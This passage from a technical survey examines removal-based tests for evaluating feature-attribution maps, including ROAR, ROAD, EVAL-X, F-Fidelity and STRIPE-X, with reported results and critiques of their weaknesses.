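Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, proposed Recursive ROAR, a version of ROAR that accounts for redundant features. In their example review, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", suppose the map ranks "great" first and the tester masks it. A retrained model can still recognise a positive review from "liked". In Recursive ROAR, the tester therefore computes a new map from the retrained model before removing anything else. If the attribution method is faithful, the new map should highlight "liked", and the tester removes it in the next round.

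They repeated the experiment with 16 artificial features, using the weights of a linear model as the map. Under ROAR, this map scored worse than the ideal order of removal, while under Recursive ROAR it gave exactly the same curve as the ideal order. On real data, where the task was to detect diabetes from long health records, gradient maps beat a random ranking only under Recursive ROAR.

In the three-feature example, A is removed based on the first map, the retrained model uses B instead, and B is removed based on the next map. Accuracy then falls, as it should. But the two maps explain different models, so the result supports the attribution method and is only weak evidence about any single map. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a model architecture instead of one trained model. The test may also miss some redundancy. To limit the number of training runs, they removed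 10% of the words in each round, so two words that can replace each other may be removed in the same round or both remain.

### Features with negative scores

Redundancy does not explain why the basic methods Hooker and colleagues tested did worse than chance. On Birdsnap, retraining after removing the 90% of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest gave an accuracy of 65.02%, close to the 66.65% for complete photographs. Retraining on a random tenth of the pixels gave only about 38%. The tenth that SmoothGrad ranked lowest was therefore unusually informative.

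In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute this to negative scores, which many methods give to features that count against the predicted class. A ranking from highest to lowest score puts irrelevant features, which score near zero, in the middle and strong counter-evidence at the bottom. When the tester removes the top 90% of features, the strong counter-evidence remains.

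Counter-evidence left in the photographs can reveal the correct class to a new model. For example, a dataset might contain 100 photographs each of trucks, cars and boats, with large wheels visible in 90 of the trucks, 60 of the cars and none of the boats. Large wheels are evidence for "truck", so they get positive scores in the truck photographs and negative scores in the car photographs. The tester therefore removes them from the trucks but leaves them in the cars. Before the removal, 40% of the photographs with large wheels showed cars. Afterwards, all of them do, so a new model can learn that large wheels mean "car".

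Cai and colleagues present a proof that removal always makes such a feature more informative about the class in which it survives, but the proof uses an approximation and the result does not hold in general. If large wheels were visible in all 100 trucks but only 5 cars, removal would lower their mutual information with the label "car" from 0.17 to 0.03 bits. The effect does occur, but its strength depends on how often the classes share features.

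A correct map can also give part of the object a negative score. Suppose a network's raw scores are 2 for "car" and 0 for "truck", which its final step converts to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding a wheel raises the raw score for "car" by 1 but the one for "truck" by 3, so the probability of "car" falls to 50%. A correct map of that probability therefore gives the wheel a negative score.

Hooker and colleagues' own results support this explanation. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top tenth of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom tenth reached 60.30%. Both tenths were far more informative than a random tenth. For SmoothGrad-Squared, which has no negative scores, the top tenth gave 55.32% and the bottom tenth only 12.40%.

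### Ranking by magnitude

The simplest remedy is to ignore the sign and first remove the features whose scores are furthest from zero. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this by squaring the scores, which gives the same order. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation then did slightly better than the random ranking instead of worse. This suggests that the sign caused much of their failure, but the sign cannot explain the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

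Plain gradients can also fail when the ranking ignores their signs. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixels by the magnitude of the gradient. They trained one set of networks on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second set's accuracy from the first's. A good map should give a positive difference, and a random ranking should give zero on average.

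The difference was positive for simple networks on photographs of house numbers. But on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Gradient maps did much better when they came from networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. Gradient maps can therefore do well on this test, depending on the network they explain.

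### Keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest before retraining, so high accuracy counts in the map's favour. In the three-feature example, a correct map ranks A first, and a model retrained on A alone reaches 100%, so redundancy no longer makes a correct map fail. But a model retrained on B alone also reaches 100%, so the test still doesn't show which copy the original model used.

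Hooker and colleagues had also tested this, calling it Keep and Retrain, and concluded that it distinguishes poorly between attribution methods. On Birdsnap, accuracy after retraining ranged across the methods from about 48% to 65% when the top 10% of pixels were kept, and from about 5% to 65% when the top 90% were removed.

Cai and colleagues reply that the second range is misleadingly wide because it mixes methods with and without negative scores. The original numbers largely bear this out. For the three basic methods, the gap between the best and the worst was about as large with either test:

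| Collection | Gap when removing the top 90% | Gap when keeping the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Food 101 | 5.2 points | 5.0 points |
| ImageNet | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |

The two tests can still favour different methods. On Birdsnap, Integrated Gradients did better than SmoothGrad-Squared when Hooker and colleagues kept the top tenth of pixels, and much worse when they removed the top 90%. A small set of pixels can be enough to classify an image even when the remaining pixels are also enough. A map does well on the removal test only if it also highlights those other useful pixels.

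### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Full retraining takes a lot of computation, and it lets the new network learn to use features that the original ignored. To reduce both problems, Cai and colleagues start from the original network and retrain only its classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal representation into class scores. They use a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, so this step takes about a hundredth of the computation.

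Freezing the earlier layers ties the test more closely to the original model. If those layers pass on nothing from feature B, a new head cannot switch to B after the tester removes feature A, so a correct map is more likely to pass.

Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small datasets. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where the original network's accuracy was 94.43%. In every row, 10% of the features remain.

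| Test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 90%, retrain fully (lower is better) | 63.34% | 74.05% | 84.16% | 79.54% |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain fully (higher is better) | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain the head (higher is better) | 19.12% | 19.81% | 23.89% | 31.57% |
| Remove the top 90% by magnitude, retrain the head (lower is better) | 19.12% | 20.04% | 20.30% | 19.65% |

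All three methods failed the first test and passed the second. However, plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave nearly the same accuracy in both tests. The top and bottom tenths of their rankings were about equally informative, so passing the second test does not show that they ranked the right features highest. No method beat the random ranking in the last test.

The results were clearer on handwritten digits. Keeping only the tenth of the features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest and retraining the head gave 96.47% accuracy, compared with 32.87% for a random tenth. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the figures were 36.26% and 15.30%.

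Freezing the earlier layers also brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. With a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 features, fully retrained networks reached 63.34% accuracy, while networks with only the head retrained reached 19.12%. The images were equally informative, so the gap arises because the frozen layers cannot adapt to them. A tester has to choose between staying close to the original model and letting the model adapt to altered images.

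### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a Swin vision transformer, retraining only the head. They combined two tests, one keeping the top-ranked features and the other removing the features with the largest magnitudes, at nine fractions from 10% to 90%. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and the smoothed version adds noise to the images along the path.

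| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50, but its curves on the Swin transformer were almost the same as those of a random ranking. The smoothed version did best on both networks.

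A single score can hide large changes in a ranking's performance as more features are removed. When Cai and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 10% of features from images for the Swin transformer, SmoothGrad's ranking gave 60.08% accuracy, well below the 72.34% for random removal. When they removed the lowest-ranked 90%, it gave 27.32%, well above the 8.01% for random removal. A tester who checked only one of these fractions could have judged SmoothGrad either better or worse than random.

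### Agreement with the expected ranking

Before running their experiments, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients. Their reasons were theoretical, mainly that Integrated Gradients compares the input with an explicit baseline. Their keeping tests produced this order on the small datasets, and they take the agreement as evidence that the tests work.

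This is weak evidence, because the quality of Integrated Gradients is one of the things a test should determine. The tests also replace removed features with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may give it an advantage. On CIFAR-10 with full retraining, Integrated Gradients led SmoothGrad by only 0.41 points, less than the variation between training runs.

In Madsen and colleagues' tests on text, the order of the methods also varied by task. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and that of a random ranking, as a percentage of the largest possible area. They used the same type of recurrent network for both of the following tasks. On short film reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 37.8% and plain gradients scored 7.6%. On questions that require combining two sentences from a passage, Integrated Gradients scored 34.6% and plain gradients scored 66.3%.

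The Swin transformer reverses the expected order of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Cai and colleagues conclude that the attribution method failed there, not the test. They suggest that the gradient may be nearly flat along much of the path from the baseline, or that interactions between features may hide their importance. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)² and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at the point (1, 1), because the gradient is zero along the whole path. Yet setting just one feature to zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

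Both explanations are plausible, and the success of the smoothed version fits the second. The maps also gave high scores to regions that look uninformative, although the network might have used them. Cai and colleagues did not test the explanations separately. If agreement with the expected order on small datasets supports the test, disagreement on the Swin transformer should count against it, unless independent evidence shows that Integrated Gradients was at fault.

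## Class information leaking through the pattern of removal

A retrained model can also keep its accuracy by using the pattern of removal. Suppose a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct map highlights the object, so the tester covers it with grey, but the grey patch still shows where the object was. A new model trained on these images can learn that grey on the left means "left", and its held-out accuracy stays at 100%. The map then scores poorly on the retraining test even though it is correct.

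Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example to introduce what they call class information leakage. The information leaks through the mask, the record of which pixels the tester removed. The original network's training did not require it to learn what a grey patch means, but a retrained one is trained on thousands of them, each with a label.

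### Separating the mask from the pixels

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues use mutual information. The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the class C, measured in bits. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. H(C|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone observes X. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C|X)

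The mutual information between X and the class C is zero when X is unrelated to the class, and equals H(C) when X determines the class. It also limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. With two equally common classes and half a bit of mutual information, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

Let M be the mask and x′ the altered image. The information that they jointly hold about the class is the same whether one counts the mask first or the image first:

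I(C; M) + I(C; x′|M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M|x′)

The vertical bar means "once this is known". Rearranging gives the decomposition:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′|M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M|x′)

The left side limits the retrained accuracy. On the right, I(C; x′|M) is the feature information, or what the remaining pixels add about the class once the mask is known. I(C; M) is the mask information, or what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

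A tester wants to measure only the feature information. The table shows what happens in the left-or-right example, in bits.

| Replacement | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Information in the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect infilling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mask reveals the class in both rows. With grey filling, a model can recover the mask from the altered image, so the mask itself adds no further information about the class and the mitigator is zero. With perfect infilling, every altered image shows an unbroken background, and the mitigator cancels the information that the mask carries about the class.

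A leak raises the retrained model's accuracy in either order of removal. This lowers a map's score when the tester removes the most relevant features first, and raises it when the tester removes the least relevant first.

### Classifying photographs from the masks alone

Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks carry by training networks on the black-and-white masks alone. They used CIFAR-10 and eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three smoothed variants of each. Masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete photographs. A network can learn to recognise a horse from a mask that follows its outline.

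Another test checked whether a retrained network could detect the mask. A small network predicted which pixels of an altered image were replacements. When the replacement was the mean colour, the small network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator was close to zero.

A retrained network could therefore have reached almost 80% even if the remaining pixels held no information. The experiment doesn't establish Rong and colleagues' conclusion that pixel values play little part in the test, because the mask and the pixels may carry the same information, and a network trained on both could use either. It does show that high accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that a map missed the important pixels. Along with negative scores, leakage may help explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than chance in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

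### Remove and Debias

Rong and colleagues propose to remedy this by making the replaced pixels hard to detect. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, their values are unknown too, so a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network might otherwise learn to recognise exact averages. The method suits photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between pixels that share a side is 0.89.

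The Remove and Debias (ROAD) test uses this replacement and measures the original network's accuracy without retraining. The table shows the rank correlations between versions of the test for the eight methods.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
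| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour and the model was retrained, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best if the least relevant were removed first. A leak of class information would produce this pattern, and this variant's masks revealed the class most clearly. When removed pixels were instead replaced with averages of their neighbours, it ranked best in both orders.

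Rong and colleagues leave out retraining because it hardly changed the rankings any more. This cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The two orders of removal still disagreed somewhat. Rong and colleagues point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels but worse at finding the most important ones. Like other infilling, neighbour averages can restore evidence that the tester meant to remove, and they fill a large hole with a smooth patch without texture.

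### The advantage of blurred maps

The shape of a mask affects the result even when it carries no information about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared removing randomly scattered pixels with removing a single randomly placed rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
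|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither procedure used a model, but the rectangles would have looked like an excellent relevance map, because a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a solid block.

Attribution methods that produce smooth maps cause solid areas to be removed, so they should share this advantage. To check this, Song and colleagues blurred existing maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, not the model, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model.

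Three image collections, nine kinds of map (including baselines) and three removal fractions gave 81 comparisons. Blurring the maps improved the average score in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. Replacing each value in a map with the highest one nearby improved it in 74 and 76, respectively. Some of the improvements were small, and the comparisons are not independent because they share images and maps. Grad-CAM did not benefit consistently, probably because its maps are already coarse.

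Song and colleagues also give an example in which processing destroys all the information about the model and still improves the score. An input consists of two random bits, and the label equals the first bit. A coin toss determines which bit the model treats as important. The map is (2, 1) if the important bit is the first and (1, 2) if it is the second. The tester sets the higher-scoring bit to zero and trains a new classifier on the result. The first bit survives half the time, and the best possible classifier reaches 75% accuracy.

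Replacing both scores with their sum and subtracting a tiny amount from the second makes the map (3, slightly less than 3), whatever the model does. The tester then always removes the first bit, and accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as an improvement. If the label had equalled the second bit, the same processing would have raised accuracy to 100%. The example shows that a meaningless improvement is possible, but the experiments with blurring are needed to show that scores tend to improve in practice.

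A better score after blurring can still be a real improvement. Blurring cannot add information to the map as a whole, but a removal test uses only the ranking of the pixels, and averaging out noise could make that ranking more faithful. Comparing scattered pixels with rectangles gives cleaner evidence, because a random map has no signal for blurring to reveal.

Blurriness also predicted most of the differences between attribution methods. Song and colleagues measured it by total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels in a mask often have the same value. A linear fit of retrained accuracy to total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the collection and the fraction removed. Blurriness may explain part of the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in Hooker and colleagues' tests, where both tended to remove whole objects. But faithful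 maps of a network that recognises objects should also form solid areas, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the lead was undeserved.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the score. A tester could also blur the random ranking until its masks are as solid as the map's.

### EVAL-X

Another way to prevent mask leakage is to train the evaluating model on masks that don't depend on the class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) after studying explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions and, in some versions, for picking few features.

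The selector and predictor networks can satisfy both goals by using a code. The selector recognises the digit in an image and picks one pixel for a 0, a different pixel for a 1, and so on. The predictor reads the digit from the pixel's position and ignores its value. On handwritten digits, a method called L2X picked a single pixel per image, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. ROAR would not reliably expose this, because a retrained model can learn the code too.

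Their test, EVAL-X, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on inputs in which a coin toss for each feature decides whether to hide it behind a special value.
2. For each test input, show this classifier only the features that the explanation selected.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of the explanation method's own predictor.

The coin tosses ignore the class, so the classifier cannot learn a code from them. One classifier also serves for every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. These are the results on handwritten digits, where a model that saw every pixel reached 97.8%:

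| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, which is almost chance. Jethani and colleagues designed both REAL-X and EVAL-X, and REAL-X's predictor trains on random masks as EVAL-X does, so some of REAL-X's success under EVAL-X comes from this shared design.

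EVAL-X assumes that its classifier can make good predictions from whatever features an explanation selects. Each digit image has 784 pixels, and the coin tosses used in training nearly always leave between 350 and 434 of them visible. An image with one visible pixel is unlike anything in the training data, so the problem of distribution shift returns. This probably matters little for L2X, because one pixel can't identify a digit, but it could distort comparisons between larger selections. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results.

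A classifier trained on the true labels measures what the selected features reveal about the data. To test an explanation of a particular model, the tester has to train the classifier on that model's predictions instead.

### Feature Perturbation Augmentation

*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) applies random masks while training the model to be explained. The tester can then run an ordinary removal test on this model without a separate evaluator.

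Their program alters half of the training batches by setting randomly chosen pixels to zero and expanding some of them into black squares of random size. The proportion of affected pixels also varies, so the network is trained on both light and heavy damage. The later removal test also sets pixels to zero, so this training makes the test images closer to what the network has already processed.

Brocki and Chung scored maps by the area between the curves for the two orders of removal, using the network's raw class score. Higher values are better. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50 that recognises dishes in Food 101:

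| Ranking | Ordinary training | Training with random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, by magnitude | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Maps with negative scores gained the most. If a pixel's negative score correctly marks it as evidence against the class, removing that pixel should raise the class score. The class score did rise in the network trained with random masks. In the ordinary network, it began to fall immediately, which suggests that the unfamiliar black pixels lowered the score more than removing the counter-evidence raised it.

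However, the two columns describe different networks. Training with masks may have made the gradients more informative as well as making the test more reliable, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Testing a map of an existing model also requires retraining that model. Retraining lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food 101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet. Brocki and Chung chose the mixture of pixels and squares by trial and error, and say that other designs could work as well. Removing pixels according to a map could still produce unfamiliar images if the removed areas are larger than the training masks or shaped differently.

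### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original model alone and fine-tune a copy. They also limit how much the tester can remove:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random features hidden, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Take the features that the map ranks highest.
3. Remove a random sample of them, never exceeding the share used in fine-tuning.
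4. Record the fall in accuracy, and repeat the procedure for the lowest-ranked features.

Suppose an input has 1,000 features and fine-tuning hid up to 100 of them. To remove half of the top 400, a tester would normally remove 200. F-Fidelity instead removes a random 100 of the 400.

To check their test, Zheng and colleagues made increasingly noisy versions of a map, up to pure noise. A good test should rank the cleanest version first and the noisiest last. The table shows the rank correlation with this order when the test removed the most relevant features first. (The paper reports these correlations with the opposite sign.) R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes random samples but doesn't fine-tune the model.

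| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the fixed model | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards. Mask leakage may be responsible, because a clean Grad-CAM map leaves a hole in the shape of the object and noise breaks up the outline. But the fixed model, which was not retrained on the masked images, also gave a reversed order. Scattered black pixels probably disturbed it more than one solid hole did. R-Fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity in the other three columns, so random sampling accounts for much of the improvement and fine-tuning mattered mainly in the hardest case.

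When the tests removed the least relevant features first, all four recovered the expected order on both image collections. On two text datasets, testing with the fixed model already ranked the noisy versions correctly in both removal orders, so fine-tuning was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first hiding random features to see how quickly the model's accuracy falls. If it barely falls, the test without fine-tuning is enough.

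This way of checking a test assumes that the original map is better than noise. It also compares noisy versions of the same map, which is easier than deciding between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. F-Fidelity assumes that the fine-tuned copy uses the same features as the original model. The limit on removal controls how many features are missing but not their arrangement, so a map may concentrate the missing features in one area even though fine-tuning spread them out.

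### Selecting features to suit the label

Training an evaluator on random masks stops it from learning to read the class from the pattern of removal, but an explanation can still make a class look more likely by omitting the evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) studies this problem in methods that compute a separate map for each class, including LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. If the tester requests the map for the true label, the highest-ranked features can predict that label better than the complete input does.

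Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and each of two independent blood tests is right 80% of the time. A classifier that sees both results can't do better than 80%, because it has to guess when they disagree. But if a map uses the true label to rank a test that supports that label first, the top-ranked result is right whenever at least one test is right, which happens 96% of the time. An evaluator trained on random masks and shown only that result would predict the class it indicates and reach 96% accuracy.

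Jethani and colleagues give a clinical example in which a patient's discharge notes, which include the phrase "denies chest pain", imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital. An explanation that leaves out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

The researchers tested seven such methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, using an evaluator trained on random masks. On all three datasets, the top features chosen by many of the methods predicted the true label better than the complete input did. Some of this could be estimation error, because the evaluator might handle small sets of features better than large ones. To gauge that error, they also tested two methods that do not use the label, whose features can outperform the complete input on average only through such error. These two methods outperformed it by a smaller margin, which suggests that most of the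 effect was leakage.

Computing the map for the predicted class removes this access to the true label, but the map can still make the prediction look more certain than it is by hiding evidence for the other classes. Jethani and colleagues prefer features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values. Methods based on this idea scored highest on two of the three datasets, but the lead was clear only for the retinal photographs. On the heart recordings, the best of these methods scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM −0.069, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

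### Gaming the evaluators

An explanation can also score high on EVAL-X by starting from the model's answer, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed with film reviews. A program took the model's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the model reached its prediction. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with 10 highlighted words per review and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the model's 92.5% on complete reviews. The accuracy was low enough to look suspicious only when the program highlighted fewer than about 10 words.

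The same researchers gamed a removal test on a fixed model. They added a detector that recognised whether a review was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them. For complete reviews, the system gave its usual answer. When the highlighted words were missing, it dropped its confidence in that answer to zero. The average drop in confidence increased from 0.18 to 0.89 for one attribution method, although the predictions and highlighted words for complete reviews did not change. Even random highlighting scored 0.65 on the modified system, higher than LIME's 0.38 on the unmodified model. An ordinary model has no such detector, but the experiment shows that good removal scores need not reflect how a model treats complete inputs.

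### Detecting a label hidden in the selection

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of the problem. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label, even for someone who already knows the values of those features.

One example uses three random bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time. If c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. An explanation highlights a in the first case and b in the second, but never c. If it highlights a, and a is 1, the value alone implies a 70% probability that the label is 1, which is the average of 90% and 50%. Someone who knows that the explanation highlights a only when c is 1 can infer c from the selection and raise this probability to 90%.

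In medicine, for example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative for a patient with chest pain. An explanation that highlights only the scan leaves out the blood test result that made the scan more informative.

In the three-bit example, ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score, because the remaining bits reveal nothing about the label. EVAL-X does better, but not well enough. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

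| Highlighted bits | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| c and whichever of a or b decides the label | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a or b decides the label | −0.44 |
| Always a | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label, although one with a lower score may still outrank explanations that don't encode it. For example, an explanation that reveals the whole input scores highest, but if explanations may highlight only one bit, the one that encodes the label scores highest.

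Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a chosen weight times the mutual information between the label and the selection, given the selected values. An explanation that doesn't encode the label has no penalty, and if the weight is large enough, any explanation that does encode the label scores lower.

They tried this on images made of four patches. Two showed a colour, and the other two showed a cat or a dog. The colour determined which animal gave the image its label.

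| Highlighted patches | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the deciding animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The deciding animal only | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the same animal patch | −0.61 | −0.61 |

STRIPE-X detected the missing colour, but it also preferred an explanation that highlights the wrong animal patch whenever the colour points to the other patch. An explanation can therefore be free of encoding and still be poor. The penalty is hard to estimate because it requires another model to predict which features the explanation will select. If that model is inaccurate, a large weight on the penalty can penalise an explanation without encoding, and a small weight can let one with encoding pass.

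Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each invented review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The researchers asked the model to judge the writer's opinion of the film and to list every word it had based its judgment on. In over 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which was needed to tell which adjective applied to the film. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that an explanation with no information about the label would receive.

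## Testing the tests with planted answers and repeated comparisons

Testers can check a removal test by building a case with a known answer and seeing whether the map that matches it gets the best score. This is stricter than Zheng and colleagues' check with noisy copies of a map, which can't show whether a removal test rates a correct map above an incorrect one. Testers can also repeat the removal test on other images and with other settings to see whether the ranking of attribution methods stays the same.

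### Reliability and validity

People who design psychological tests distinguish validity from reliability. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied these ideas to removal tests by treating each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. They measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

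α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a tester knows that method A is the most faithful, B the second most and C the least. The table shows how four imaginary tests might rank them on three images.

| Test | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | 1 |
| Always backwards | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A | 1 |
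| No pattern | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | −0.33 |
| Right on average | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | 0.26 |

Alpha is equally high for a test that is always right and one that is always backwards, so high reliability does not establish validity. A low alpha is a reason not to trust the result for a single image, but the average over many images may still be right. The last test, for example, gets the order wrong on two of the three images, yet its average ranks for A, B and C (1.3, 2.0 and 2.7) are in the correct order.

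### Planting a cue that the model has to use

To measure validity, a tester can add a cue to the training images and check whether maps highlight it. But the model may not use the cue, even if it matches the label. If a hospital stamps a watermark on all its cancer X-rays, a network may learn to use the watermark, the tumours or both, so a map that doesn't highlight the watermark may be correct.

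Gevaert and colleagues describe how Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from one photograph collection into scenes from another, so that the tester knows where the object is, and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene. Yang and Kim also argued that when a network classifies scenes, the object should get more credit the more strongly it correlates with the label. Zhou and colleagues object that the network could ignore the object however strong the correlation is. They found a similar problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal and a correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. A network trained on that dataset was accurate when given only the background, only the animal, or both.

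Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the other evidence unreliable:

1. Take a dataset with two classes. Keep each label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Add the cue according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a model on these images and measure its accuracy on held-out ones.

A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.5, the labels are random and only the cue can help predict them. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test labels correctly is then less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a model with that accuracy must be using the cue.

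The absence of a cue can also be evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. A map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image would then be correct, so Zhou and colleagues count relevance at either edge as correct.

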